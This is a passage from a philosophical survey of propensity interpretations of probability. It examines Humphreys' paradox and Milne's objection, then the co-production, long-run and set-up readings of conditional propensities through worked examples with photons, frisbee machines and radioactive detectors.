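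For the same reason, Milne was arguing against not only propensity theories but every realist single-case theory, meaning any theory that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of a particular trial and locates them in the physical world. Such a theory need not treat probabilities as tendencies or causes, so denying that they are does not answer his argument. It does need some events to be undetermined, because in a deterministic world every real single-case probability would be 0 or 1. If only the future is undetermined, then only events that come after the condition can have a probability between 0 and 1.

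Milne considered three ways out and found none attractive:

- Ignore conditional probabilities. The theory would then interpret only a quantity with a total of 1, which is also true of lengths in suitable units, and not the probability calculus.
- Allow real single-case probabilities between 0 and 1 for events that are already determined.
- Hold that the past and present are as undetermined as the future.

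Milne thought it far better to give up real single-case probabilities, even though propensity theorists had hoped to provide them. He saw no such difficulty for propensities to produce long-run frequencies. The following year, however, in *Physical probabilities*, Milne (1987) rejected propensity analyses of probability altogether and treated probability as a property of types of trial, with no underlying disposition.

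Cusbert defends the third way out in *The arrow of chance*, which argues that the past can be chancy in some possible cases of backwards causation. Fixity would then not hold universally, but this would not help with two ordinary coins, because nobody thinks the second toss affects the first. Lewis held that past events have only chances of 0 and 1. Meacham points out that this follows from Lewis's theory only if we also assume that whatever determines the chances is admissible evidence. The assumption matters because the history of the world is part of what determines the chances, and anyone who knew the whole history would know how the first coin had landed.

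Milne's list omits a fourth option, which is to deny that a conditional chance has to exist when its condition is met. Schwarz defines the probability of a 2 given an even number as the die toss's propensity to produce a result that is both even and a 2, divided by its propensity to produce an even number. Both propensities exist before the throw, so it does not matter that no chance remains afterwards. This answers Milne's question about what the 1/3 measures. Whether such a ratio is itself a tendency, or only a comparison of two tendencies, is a question for the co-production reading. Lyon (2014), in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, treats Milne's problem and Humphreys' paradox as special cases of a more general one.

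### Do the values add up?

The law of total probability provides a way to check each principle. A photon's overall propensity to reach the mirror should be the average of its propensity given that it passes through and its propensity given that it does not, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The values from Bayes' theorem pass this test:

Pr(I) = 1 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The table compares these values with those from the three principles. Its last two columns show each conditional value multiplied by the propensity of its condition. Applied forwards in time, the multiplication rule gives 0.4 for both columns, because half of the photons that reach the mirror pass through.

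| Source of the values | Pr(I given T) | Pr(I given not-T) | Pr(I) by the law of total probability | Pr(I and T) | Pr(I and not-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Zero influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixity, if a photon that fails to pass missed the mirror | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fixity, if a photon that fails to pass bounced off the mirror | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

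CI gives the right total for any set-up, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number whatever the weights. But it divides the total wrongly, making the propensity to reach the mirror and pass through 0.08 too low and the propensity to reach it and not pass through 0.08 too high. These errors cancel, so CI satisfies the law of total probability even though it breaks the multiplication rule. On the temporal-evolution reading, then, the multiplication rule fails, and Bayes' theorem fails with it.

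Zero influence breaks both rules. It implies that the photon had no propensity to reach the mirror, although 800 in every 1,000 do reach it. Swinburne (2002), in *Bayes's Theorem*, shows what happens if someone accepts zero influence and still insists on the calculus. Reversing the value of 0 by Bayes' theorem gives:

Pr(T given I) = 0 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.

The same calculation applies to any earlier event with a positive propensity, so no event could have a propensity to bring about a later one. Swinburne concludes that "there cannot be any propensities at all" on these terms, and that a propensity theorist needs either different axioms or a more careful account of what the formulas mean.

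Degrees of causal influence also break a simpler rule of the calculus, that the probabilities of an event and its negation under the same condition add up to 1. The photon reaches or misses the mirror before it could pass through, so T influences neither outcome, and both have a propensity of 0 given T, which adds up to 0. That is reasonable for a measure of influence, but it means the measure is not a conditional probability.

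Fixity gives a total of 0.4 or 1, so the renormalisation reading breaks the law of total probability. That reading also breaks the multiplication rule, but only for photons that do not pass through. Humphreys attributed the conflict between fixity and Bayes' theorem to cases in which Pr(I given T) is 0. No such cases arise with the mirror, but they would in the variant where photons can also reach the far side by another route.

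The conflict disappears if the later event is a perfect record of the earlier one. If clear glass replaces the mirror, every photon that reaches the glass passes through, and Pr(T) rises to 0.8. Fixity and Bayes' theorem then both imply that the propensity to have reached the glass is 1 for photons that pass through and 0 for those that do not. These values give a total propensity to reach the glass of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. A half-silvered mirror gives a worse record, because a photon that does not pass through may or may not have reached the mirror.

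Fixity also suggests that the 2/3 from Bayes' theorem is an average over many photons. Of every 1,000 photons, 600 do not pass through the mirror. Of these, 400 have reached it and get the value 1, while 200 have missed it and get the value 0, so the average is 2/3. The same is true of Milne's coins, where the first coin landed heads in about half of the trials in which the second did. A defender of fixity can therefore accept 2/3 as a frequency, or as the credence of someone who knows only that a photon did not pass through, but not as the propensity of any single photon.

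Humphreys concluded that switching from one reading to another cannot rescue the claim that propensities are probabilities. The arithmetic supports him for the three readings tested here, because the multiplication rule fails on all of them and the law of total probability holds only on the temporal-evolution reading.

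## Can the calculus be kept if a propensity belongs to the whole set-up?

The calculus can be kept if a conditional propensity compares two things the set-up may do, rather than measuring the influence of one event on another. This is the co-production reading, one of the four that Humphreys compared in 2004. Before the photon leaves, the source and the mirror together have a propensity to produce each complete sequence of events that might follow. The propensity for outcome A given outcome B is the propensity for both divided by the propensity for B, whichever happens first.

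Humphreys credits David Miller with inventing this reading and traces it to Miller's 1994 book *Critical Rationalism*. Miller had already defended conditional propensities against Humphreys and Milne in *Single-case probabilities* (1991), and he returned to them in a short 2002 paper. Christopher McCurdy defended a similar view in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996), arguing that propensities provide "a consistent and useful interpretation of the probability calculus".

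### Four courses of events

On the earlier illustrative figures, the set-up has a propensity of 0.4 to send a photon to the mirror and through it, 0.4 to send one to the mirror but not through it, 0.2 to send one that misses the mirror and does not pass through, and 0 to send one that misses it and still passes through. The overall propensity to pass through is 0.4, so:

Pr(I given T) = Pr(I and T) / Pr(T) = 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.

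For a photon that does not pass through, the value is 0.4 / 0.6, or 2/3. Bayes' theorem also gives this value, and the value of 1 for a photon that does pass through. The 1 means only that, in this set-up, a photon cannot pass through the mirror without first reaching it.

Replacing the mirror shows that no influence runs backwards. Suppose the new mirror lets through a quarter of the photons that reach it. The first two propensities become 0.2 and 0.6, and the others stay the same. Pr(I) is still 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, as Humphreys said it should be, so the source is no more likely to hit the mirror than before. Pr(I given T) is still 1, but Pr(I given not-T) rises from 2/3 to 0.6 / 0.8 = 3/4, because more of the photons that hit the mirror now fail to pass through and so make up a larger share of all the failures.

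This definition cannot lead to a contradiction, because any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 obey the calculus, including Bayes' theorem, once conditional values are ratios of their sums. But the argument assumes that propensities for whole courses of events are non-negative, add up to 1 and obey additivity, which is what Suppes wanted somebody to prove. Miller does not claim to have proved it. In 2002 he called it "a factual matter" whether propensities obey the calculus. In *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones* (Three Steps from Frequencies to Propensities), Miller (2007) justifies the assumption on the grounds that, together with the law of large numbers, it explains why long series of independent trials nearly always settle to stable frequencies. He leaves the question of why propensities obey the axioms until somebody has a deeper theory.

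The reading also gives a physical meaning to the 0.32 for the failed light bulb. Before the company makes a bulb, it has a propensity of 0.014 to produce one that comes from factory B and fails early, and a propensity of 0.044 to produce one that fails early from either factory. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.32. Both propensities belong to the company and its factories, so we don't have to say that a burnt-out bulb has a propensity to have come from B. In the same way, the 3/4 for Salmon's corpse would be the ratio of two propensities that the world had while the victim was still alive.

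### How large is the set-up?

Miller illustrates the single-case view with a quincunx, a board on which balls fall through rows of pins into slots. He assigns the propensities to the whole apparatus, because without the slots there would be no results to have propensities for. Mellor had objected that this is like saying a grain of salt together with a bucket of water is soluble. The objection has some force for salt, which stays soluble wherever it is, but a ball on its own has no tendency to end up in the third slot.

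Outside the laboratory it is harder to say where the set-up ends. Miller considers the propensity for a particular person to die on 15 March next year. It depends on the person's age and health, the loyalty of his friends and much else, and small distant causes can have large effects. Miller therefore ultimately attributes propensities to the state of the universe at a time. He does not mean that everything in the universe affects every photon. He draws an analogy with his annual income, which by definition includes any money he earns abroad, even though in some years he earns none there.

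Nobody can recreate the state of the universe to check a propensity, and Gillies complained that this turns a scientific theory into a metaphysical one. Miller concedes that a single statement about a single-case propensity cannot be tested alone, but says the same is true of a statement about a body's velocity at an instant. Physicists test many such statements together, for example by assuming that the body moves uniformly for a while. For propensities, the corresponding assumption is that a set-up keeps the same propensities over many trials. This is a fair reply for photons and radioactive atoms, where the assumption is plausible, but it helps much less with one man's death.

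### When is the condition "given"?

Miller thinks the paradox comes from "a subtle misreading" of the phrase "given that". People take it to mean that the condition has already happened when the other event is due. If we ask about a photon's propensity to reach the mirror given that it later passes through, we then imagine that it has already passed through and that whether it reached the mirror is settled. Miller instead makes the supposition at the earlier time, when the propensity exists. Before the photon leaves, we suppose that it will pass through, and ask how the set-up's propensities are divided among the courses of events in which it does.

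The difference matters most for a photon that does not pass through. If we suppose at the start that it will not pass through, it could still either bounce off the mirror or miss it, and 2/3 is a sensible value. After the event, one of these has happened and the value is 1 or 0. Miller accepts this. He holds that the value can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only while the condition is still in the future, so he can agree with Milne about the chances after a coin has landed and still assign different chances before the toss.

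Swinburne presents Miller's proposal as a way to keep the standard axioms by making every physical probability relative to a time. That is accurate, but specifying a time does not by itself define a conditional probability. Miller describes it as the propensity of the world to develop into one where the first event happens, "given that" it develops into one where the second does, which is circular because "given that" is the phrase to be explained. Defining the conditional probability as the ratio Pr(I and T)/Pr(T) avoids the circularity, since both terms are unconditional.

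Humphreys calls Miller's answer powerful against the versions of the paradox that use zero influence or fixity. He denies that it answers the original version, because CI sets the photon's inverse propensity at 0.8, and someone can accept that value without supposing that passing through the mirror is already over. This objection is correct if Miller relies only on his diagnosis of "given that". To reject CI, he also needs either the ratio or the arguments of McCurdy, with whom he said he was "largely in agreement".

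### McCurdy's case against CI

Calculating Pr(I given T) from Bayes' theorem and then using the result to defend the theorem would be circular. McCurdy claims that the calculation is unnecessary. The apparatus is arranged so that if it produces a photon that passes through the mirror, it must also produce one that reaches the mirror. Anyone who knows the arrangement can therefore see that the value is 1. McCurdy grants that one of Humphreys' three assumptions, the zero propensity to pass through without reaching the mirror, also conveys this information. But he insists that the value must be 1 because of the arrangement, not because of that number.

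McCurdy's claim is about the physical structure that exists before the photon leaves. Humphreys acknowledges that this is more than the familiar point that someone who finds a photon behind the mirror can be sure how it got there. On Schwarz's account in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, Humphreys accepts CI and rejects the value of 1, while McCurdy does the opposite.

McCurdy's argument works only where the arrangement rules something out. In the variant where photons that miss the mirror can reach the far side by another route, suppose their propensity to do so is 0.1. The total propensity for T is then 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.42, and Pr(I given T) is 0.4 / 0.42, or about 0.95. Finding that number requires the propensities of the separate routes and a decision to divide one propensity by another, not just knowledge of which routes are open. A believer in CI can also agree with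 McCurdy that, in the original set-up, no photon will pass through without reaching the mirror, but still deny that this is what a conditional propensity measures. So the argument shows that the value of 1 has a physical basis, but it will persuade only those who already read the condition as McCurdy does.

McCurdy also proposes a reason why CI fails. He accepts that nothing that happens after the photon reaches the mirror influences whether it gets there. But he says that reaching the mirror and passing through it share causal factors that operate between the start and the arrival. If the set-up produces a photon that passes through, the set-up must have exhibited certain factors, and some of these also influenced whether the photon reached the mirror. The photon's initial direction would be an example.

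### Alpha particles in an imperfect detector

In his first reply, Humphreys challenged these common causes. He suspected that the mirror example made them look more plausible than they are, because readers can easily imagine that what happens to a photon is nearly settled once it sets off in the right direction. He therefore replaced the photon with an alpha particle, which a radioactive atom emits at random.

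A spherical detector completely surrounds a radioactive source. Shielding keeps out radiation from elsewhere, but the detector misses some particles. Let E be the emission of an alpha particle during a short interval and D its later detection. The example has the same structure as the mirror example, with emission in place of reaching the mirror and detection in place of passing through. But radioactive decay is irreducibly random, so nothing before the emission could be a common cause of the emission and the detection. Humphreys concludes that CI is "evidently true" here and that the propensity for emission given detection is therefore less than 1.

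Suppose the propensity for emission during the interval is 0.3 and the detector registers 90 per cent of particles. The set-up then has a propensity of 0.27 to emit a particle and detect it, 0.03 to emit one and miss it, 0.70 to emit nothing and detect nothing, and 0 to detect a particle it has not emitted. The ratios are:

Pr(E given D) = 0.27 / 0.27 = 1,

Pr(E given not-D) = 0.03 / 0.73 = 0.04.

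CI requires 0.3 in both cases. The ratios depend on the shielding, which prevents detection without emission, and on the detector's reliability, which makes non-detection good evidence that nothing was emitted. They do not require a common cause, because emission and detection are correlated by one causing the other, as in the photon example.

The example therefore counts against McCurdy's explanation of why CI fails, but not against the definition. It also doesn't affect his argument from the arrangement, since anyone who examines the shielded detector can see that it registers only particles from the source. Humphreys is right that the atom's tendency to decay stays at 0.3 whatever the detector does later. A co-production theorist agrees, and writes this tendency as Pr(E) = 0.3. Humphreys would get a contradiction only if Pr(E given D) also meant that unchanging tendency, but on the co-production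 reading it means a ratio.

### A puzzling entry in Humphreys' table

Humphreys nevertheless claimed that a version of the paradox exists on all four readings. His summary table marks each of the three principles as true or false on each reading. In the publisher's proof of his article, the row for the co-production reading marks CI as true and the other two principles as false. These entries are hard to reconcile with the article's statements that this reading defines conditional propensities by the usual ratio and requires the propensity for emission given detection to be 1.

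The mirror is enough to test all three principles against the ratio, because each is supposed to hold for every earlier and later event.

| Principle | Pr(I given T) should be | Pr(I given not-T) should be | Ratios for the mirror | Does the principle hold? | Entry in Humphreys' table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 and 2/3 | No | True |
| Fixity | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 and 2/3 | No | False |
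| Zero influence | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2/3 | No | False |

On this reading, CI holds for some pairs of events, such as two independent tosses of a coin, where the ratio and the unconditional propensity are both 1/2. But it fails whenever the earlier event makes a difference to the later one.

The entry does not look like a misprint, because Humphreys writes that exactly one principle is true on each reading, and if CI were marked false, the first row would have no true principle. Perhaps he meant that later events do not change the tendencies of the initial set-up, which a co-production theorist would accept. But that is a claim about Pr(I), and the paradox requires a second value for the ratio.

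So Humphreys' claim holds for three of his readings and fails for the fourth. He grants elsewhere in the article that the co-production reading preserves the formal structure of probability for the outcomes. If it does, his conclusion that switching readings cannot save the view that propensities are probabilities must depend on his second reply. That reply is that the co-production reading keeps the calculus by giving up conditional propensities.

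### Is the ratio a propensity?

Humphreys objects that the reading relates two probabilities where it should relate two concrete events. Meeting someone with influenza is supposed to affect a person's tendency to fall ill. But if the conditional propensity is only a function of two unconditional ones, he argues, nothing has affected that tendency. He says this gives "conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities", where "absolute" means unconditional.

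He is right that the ratio is not itself a tendency to produce anything, since it is a comparison of two tendencies. McCurdy says that conditional propensities measure the strength of the system's propensity to produce the two events in the manner specified, but the photon's propensity to produce both is 0.4, and the ratio is 1. Suppose someone turns the source away so that a photon has a propensity of 0.0008 to reach the mirror. The propensity to reach it and pass through is now 0.0004, and so is the propensity to pass through. The ratio of these two propensities is still 1, though the set-up has almost no tendency to produce either event.

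Whether that is a loss depends on what conditional propensities were for. One use is to predict how a tendency will change as events unfold, and the ratio works well for this. Suppose that on Monday a man has a propensity of 0.1 to meet a carrier of influenza. If he meets one, his propensity to fall ill will be 0.20, and if he does not, it will be 0.01. His overall propensity on Monday to fall ill is 0.02 + 0.009 = 0.029. If he meets the carrier on Tuesday, his propensity to fall ill rises to 0.20, which equals Monday's ratio, 0.02 / 0.1. A theory with only absolute propensities can describe the meeting's effect on his tendency to fall ill by comparing Monday with Tuesday. So Humphreys goes too far when he says that anyone who holds such a theory must deny that conditions can physically affect a disposition.

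The backward ratio, for having met the carrier given that he falls ill, is 0.02 / 0.029, or 0.69. But if he does fall ill on Friday, his propensity to have met the carrier will be 1 or 0. It is never 0.69. On Monday the two ratios are equally good comparisons, but only the forward one is also the strength of a tendency he may later have. Someone who expects propensities to have a direction can find it in how they change over time, even though the calculus treats both ratios alike on any one day.

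Conditional propensities were also used to measure causal influence, but the ratio cannot do this even when the condition comes first. Suppose a device has a propensity of 0.5 to produce a pulse, which lights a lamp after one second and rings a bell after two. Neither can happen without the pulse. The propensity for the bell given the lamp is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and once the lamp is on, the bell is certain to ring. But the lamp does not cause the bell to ring, since the bell would ring just as reliably if the lamp had been removed beforehand. Anyone who wanted conditional propensities to measure how much one event contributes to another therefore loses that measure on the co-production reading.

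The information about causes can still come from elsewhere. *The propensity theory* (2007) deals with inverse probabilities by restating the theory in terms of Judea Pearl's approach to causality. Pearl, a computer scientist, represents causes with arrows in a diagram and distinguishes between seeing a lamp light up and intervening to switch it on. The bell is certain if we see the lamp light up, but switching the lamp on by hand leaves the bell's propensity at 0.5. Because the diagram records the causes, the ratio no longer has to measure influence.

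Philosophers have judged the co-production reading differently depending on which use they had in mind. Fitelson wrote in his 2003 review of Swinburne's volume that Miller had sketched "a perfectly coherent and sensible propensity theory" that is also a theory of probability. *Propensities and conditional probabilities* (2011) reviewed the existing solutions after Humphreys' replies of 2004, found none of them completely satisfactory, and proposed another. Fitelson is right that Miller's theory is coherent, and Humphreys does not dispute this in his second reply.

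The charge of having "only absolute propensities" does not quite fit Miller himself, because he also uses conditional propensities that cannot be ratios. In his 2007 article, he argues that genuinely new possibilities can arise only through chance events that have a propensity of zero. By the multiplication rule, an event with zero propensity can have a positive propensity only given a condition whose own propensity is zero. For example, a spinning pointer may stop at any point on a dial, so its propensity to stop exactly at the top is zero. A machine might read the pointer's position and choose a mirror accordingly, so that a photon has a propensity of 1/4 to pass through given that the pointer stops exactly at the top. The ratio would be 0 / 0, which has no value. The multiplication rule is satisfied, since 1/4 × 0 = 0, but any other number would satisfy it too. The value of 1/4 therefore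 has to come from the mirror that the machine would choose, which is a physical fact about what happens after the condition.

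## Do long-run propensities avoid the problem?

Long-run propensities avoid the contradiction, but they give much less information about a single trial. Gillies' theory requires only that repeatable conditions tend to produce frequencies approximately equal to the probabilities. Frequencies obey Bayes' theorem whichever event came first, so propensities that only have to match frequencies can obey it too. Milne exempted long-run theories from his argument, and in *Varieties of propensity* (2000) Gillies defended one against the single-case theories of Miller and Fetzer.

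### Two frisbee machines

Gillies took his example from John Earman and Salmon. A factory has two machines that make frisbees. The first makes 800 a day, of which 1 per cent are defective, and the second makes 200 a day, of which 2 per cent are defective. Each day's output includes 8 defective frisbees from the first machine and 4 from the second. In the evening, somebody picks one frisbee at random from the thousand. If it is defective, the probability that it came from the first machine is, by the calculus, 8/12, or 2/3. As with the failed light bulb, it would be odd to say that the frisbee has a tendency of 2/3 to have come from the first machine.

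Gillies instead attributes the 2/3 to the repeatable conditions of a day's run of both machines followed by a random draw. The frisbee itself therefore doesn't need a tendency to have been made by a particular machine. In a passage that Humphreys quotes, Gillies imagines repeating these conditions every day but noting only the days on which the selected frisbee is defective. On about two-thirds of those days, the first machine will have made it. If the frequencies matched the propensities exactly, the selected frisbee would be defective on 1,200 of 100,000 days, and the first machine would have made it on 800 of those 1,200.

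CI would require a value of 0.8, because the first machine makes 80 per cent of all frisbees and a later defect cannot change which machine made a given frisbee. On Gillies' reading, CI is false here, since the second machine's frisbees turn up more often on the days he keeps than on days in general. A defender of CI will object, as with the photons, that this selects cases by what happens later. Gillies takes the condition to require this selection, which also makes Pr(I given T) equal to 1 for the photon.

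Humphreys thinks the word "note" makes the reading sound dependent on an observer. He instead refers to the set of outcomes in which the frisbee is defective, and grants that the revised reading is objective. He mainly objects that the view makes propensities depend on a choice of reference class, the collection of cases in which we count the frequency.

### Which repetitions count?

Suppose, using invented figures, that 6 of the first machine's 8 defective frisbees are cracked and 2 are warped, while 1 of the second machine's 4 is cracked and 3 are warped. The first machine then made the frisbee on 2/3 of the days with a defective one, but on only 2/5 of the days with a warped one. A person holding a warped frisbee may ask which number is the propensity for that frisbee to have come from the first machine. Popper introduced propensities partly to escape such questions, and Humphreys concludes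 that Gillies' account, though ingenious, cannot be a complete account of propensities.

The two numbers do not contradict each other, because each belongs to a conditional propensity with its own stated condition, and the calculus also gives different values under different conditions. The objection is more serious for unconditional propensities, where the question does not specify which conditions to hold fixed. Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, argues that if we define the series by too many features of a trial, it contains only that trial. If we use too few, the trial belongs to several series with different frequencies. Choosing the series with the same generating conditions does not help, since every set of conditions generates some long run.

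Single-case theorists have a related problem. They can avoid choosing between rival series by including every detail of a trial. But Eagle, following Howson, points out that no other trial shares all those details, so these theorists have no rule for learning about one trial from others.

Humphreys adds that a long-run theorist may need an objective criterion of randomness. A device that alternates heads and tails produces heads half the time, but anyone who bets on every second result can win every bet. Gillies excludes such sequences by requiring the repetitions to be independent. According to Suárez, this requirement also lets Gillies explain why no gambling system beats a genuine game of chance.

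### Conditions and outcomes

Gillies holds that every objective probability is conditional on some set of repeatable conditions S. In the factory example, the selected frisbee's propensity of 0.012 to be defective is its propensity to be defective given S, which he calls a fundamental conditional probability. The probability of 2/3 is non-fundamental because it is conditional on both S and the defect, which is an outcome of S.

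This distinction helps answer Eagle's objection that propensity theorists can make sense of only one kind of conditional probability. If someone tosses a fair coin, the propensity for heads is 1/2. The ratio definition would also require a propensity for someone to toss the coin, and it is unclear what that would be. Gillies can treat the toss as part of S, so that it needs no probability of its own, and use the ratio only for outcomes such as the defect.

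Suárez asks whether the distinction could also answer Salmon's corpse example. Perhaps only fundamental conditional probabilities are propensities. A shot through the head is among the conditions that generate a death, but the reverse is not true, so the probability of a shot given a death would not have to be a propensity.

Suárez rejects this answer with his travel example, in which he has a 0.9 probability of flying to North America in spring. He flies there in every season, so spring is not among the conditions that generate his flights, and the 0.9 counts as non-fundamental even though it looks as clear a propensity as any. One could treat spring flights as a separate type of event with their own generating conditions, but Suárez replies that the only good reason to do so would be that a different propensity produces them, which makes the account circular.

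Suárez concludes that the long-run theory faces a dilemma. If Gillies keeps identifying propensities with objective probabilities, Suárez considers the theory incoherent, because Salmon's examples and Humphreys' paradox refute that identification. If Gillies gives it up, propensities become underlying properties that explain frequencies but that no experiment tests directly. Gillies had criticised single-case theories as metaphysical for this reason. Suárez, whose own theory separates propensities from probabilities, willingly accepts this consequence.

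The charge of incoherence goes too far. Suárez notes that Gillies seems to interpret both kinds of conditional probability as propensities, so the travel example refutes a defence that Gillies may not have wanted. Humphreys' contradiction also needs CI, which is false on the long-run reading. Gillies does lose the link between propensities and the direction of causation, but he appears willing to lose it, since *Causality, propensity, and bayesian networks* (2002) argues that propensities in his sense are not causes. Salmon's corpse is therefore no counterexample, because Gillies' propensity for a shot given a death measures only how often shootings occur among deaths under repeatable conditions. But propensities in this sense won't help anyone who wanted them to describe how causes produce their effects.

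### How long is the long run?

Several of Eagle's objections concern infinite series, because he takes a long-run propensity to have the value that the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. In an infinite series that alternates heads and tails, half the results are heads. If we rearrange the same results so that two tails come before each head, the frequency of heads becomes 1/3. A fair coin could also produce one head, one tail, two heads, two tails, four heads, four tails and so on. The frequency of heads would then swing between 1/2 and about 2/3 without settling.

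These cases are awkward for a theory that defines probability as a limit, but Gillies (1973) rejected that definition and treated probability as an undefined term. His later account requires only that the frequency in a long series be approximately equal to the probability. This also answers Eagle's point that a fair coin cannot land heads exactly half the time in an odd number of tosses.

Approximate equality does not close the gap between probability and frequency that Rosenthal pointed out, so Gillies adds a rule for deciding when an observed frequency counts as refuting a hypothesis about a propensity. The rule makes such hypotheses testable in practice. But it gives long-run theories less of an advantage than Gillies supposed, because single-case theorists who assume, as Miller does, that propensities are constant can use it too.

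Eagle also argues that a fixed long-run frequency would make the trials depend on one another. If exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses had to be heads and the first 400 were all heads, only 100 of the remaining 600 could be heads. This would be a strange sort of chance, but Gillies is not committed to it, because he requires only a tendency towards a frequency of about 1/2. Even if the theory required the frequency to have a limit of 1/2 in an infinite sequence of tosses, 400 early heads would not constrain the later tosses, since no finite number of results can change a limit.

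It is harder to explain how a propensity can affect a long series without affecting each trial in it. If it acts on every draw from the factory's output, it looks like a single-case propensity. If it acts only on the series as a whole, something has to coordinate the separate draws so that they produce a stable frequency. Eagle considers the idea that the propensity works like a law of nature, but finds that physics has no separate law for each kind of set-up that produces stable frequencies.

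Humphreys's answer is that single-case propensities produce the long-run ones when conditions are stable. Gillies would not accept this, because it adds to the theory the single-case propensities he wanted to avoid. In the factory, each draw would have a propensity of 0.8 to yield a frisbee from the first machine and 0.2 to yield one from the second, and the machines would have propensities of 0.01 and 0.02 to produce a defect. Multiplying these forward propensities gives 0.008 for a defective frisbee from the first machine and 0.004 for one from the second, so over many days two-thirds of the defective frisbees drawn will come from the first machine. On this account, the long-run value of 2/3 does not require any single frisbee to have an inverse propensity.

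### Propensity or hypothetical frequency?

Somebody draws a defective frisbee only about once every 83 days, so 100 such days would take almost 23 years, and the machines would wear out or change in that time. So in practice, the 2/3 is a claim about what would happen if the conditions stayed the same. A frequency theorist can make the same claim without mentioning propensities.

In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) defends a frequency theory in which a probability is always relative to well-defined conditions, including how the trial starts, how somebody observes the result and what the surroundings are like. Popper claimed that such frequentists have conceded the propensity theory. Vervoort argues the reverse, that the propensity theory is a cut-down version of a detailed frequency theory. Since a typical definition of propensity still refers to the frequencies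 that certain conditions produce, he finds the theory's added value "far from obvious". Henry Kyburg made a similar charge in 1974. Eagle, though himself a critic of propensity theories, rejects it, arguing that propensities help to explain which trials belong in the same series.

Vervoort's own comparison with magnetism suggests what a propensity theorist might add. If a magnetometer that has steadily shown 0.5 tesla begins to show 0.7, physicists assume that the conditions have changed and look for the cause. Vervoort recommends doing the same when a frequency fails to settle. This is sensible, but he is then treating the conditions as responsible for the frequency, which is most of what Gillies means by a propensity. They still differ over what makes it true that the frequency would be 2/3 in years of production that never take place. Gillies can point to a present property of the factory,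 whereas Vervoort treats the unperformed repetitions as an ordinary scientific idealisation.

Suárez makes the same point by asking why we should attribute the propensity to a series at all if the physical conditions determine which series matters. He would drop the series and keep the physical property, whereas Vervoort would do the reverse. Neither change would affect the value of 2/3. Bayes' theorem holds for long-run propensities because it holds for the frequencies they produce, so its success here is not evidence that propensities exist.

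### One frisbee, one atom

*The propensity theory* starts from the observation that probability matters because people use it to make decisions, and that decisions concern single cases. Suppose a manager finds a defective frisbee and has time to inspect only one machine. Gillies can tell her that, over many such days, the first machine makes the defective frisbee about two-thirds of the time, but not the propensity for this frisbee to have come from it, because according to Suárez he thinks single-case chances can only be subjective.

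She can still adopt 2/3 as her credence and inspect the first machine. If she then notices that the frisbee is warped, she should change her credence to 2/5 and inspect the second. She is following a rule about belief, which is to use the frequency for the most specific relevant conditions she knows about. The long-run theory supplies the frequencies but not the rule. Eagle makes the related point that giving each trial the same probability as the series requires an additional assumption.

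The rule is harder to apply to people. Suárez mentions the probability that a person will die of a heart attack at 40, which depends on whether we count men or women, smokers or non-smokers, Europeans or Africans. A doctor who keeps adding details will soon have no comparable patients left. She has to stop somewhere, and a colleague may reasonably stop at a different point.

This difficulty largely disappears with radioactive atoms, because nobody knows how to sort them by how likely they are to decay. Vervoort accepts talk of a single atom's tendency to decay only as a metaphor for what happens in large collections of atoms, and sees no relevant difference between an atom and a die. Someone betting on whether one atom will decay will stake the same amount whether or not she agrees with him.

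## Does the paradox vanish if causal conditions are kept outside the probability function?

The contradiction in the mirror example vanishes if 0.8 and 1 are values of two different quantities. Several philosophers think they are, because "the probability of A given B" can mean two things. B may be the set-up that generates the probabilities, as in "the probability of heads given that someone tosses this coin", or one outcome among others, as in "the probability of a 2 given an even number". A probability function covers the outcomes, so Bayes' theorem can relate any two of them. If the function doesn't also cover the set-up, the theorem can't give the probability of the set-up given an outcome.

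### Three uses of "given"

In 2011, Schwarz distinguished three uses of "the probability of A given B". B is an outcome in what he called the ratio usage and a set-up in what he called the set-up usage. In the third, which statisticians often use, B is a number that fixes the probabilities. For example, the probability of two heads in three tosses, given a bias of 1/2, is 3/8. Many non-Bayesian statisticians regard the bias as a fixed feature of the coin with no probability of its own, so they have no prior probability to put into Bayes' theorem.

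Schwarz recommends a separate notation for each use. Every set-up S has its own probability function, Pr_S, which obeys the calculus. In this notation, CI compares set-ups:

Pr_TS(I) = Pr_not-TS(I) = Pr_S(I) = 0.8.

The value from Bayes' theorem, by contrast, is a ratio within one set-up:

Pr_S(I given T) = 1.

The two statements don't conflict. They are easy to confuse because Humphreys writes the background conditions after "given", next to T. But the background conditions include the source and the mirror, while T is something they may produce.

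John Norton (2008), in *Propensities*, points out that independence is symmetric in the probability calculus. If reaching the mirror is independent of passing through it, then passing through is independent of reaching it, which is plainly false. The new notation avoids this version of the paradox by expressing comparisons between set-ups, which need not be symmetric. If a technician turns the source so that only 40 per cent of photons reach the mirror, the propensity to pass through falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If she instead replaces the mirror with clear glass, the propensity to arrive stays at 0.8.

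The weak point is the set-up TS, which Schwarz admits is "somewhat odd" because part of it comes after the photon has reached the mirror. As an alternative, he suggests reading "S without T" as a set-up with an opaque mirror and setting the other case aside. This works well for photons that do not pass through. With a metal plate in place of the mirror, none of the 1,000 photons pass through and 800 of them reach the plate, so the value is 0.8, which agrees with CI. With the half-silvered mirror, the value is still 2/3, which agrees with Bayes' theorem.

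### A propensity as a label

Suárez (2017), in *The Chances of Propensities*, builds a similar separation into a theory of propensities. He distinguishes a propensity, such as a coin's fairness, from the chance that displays it on each toss, such as 1/2 for heads. He writes Pr_a(b) for the chance of outcome b under propensity a. The propensity is a label for the probability function, not one of the events to which the function assigns a probability. The function therefore assigns no probability, not even zero, to "the coin is fair and lands heads".

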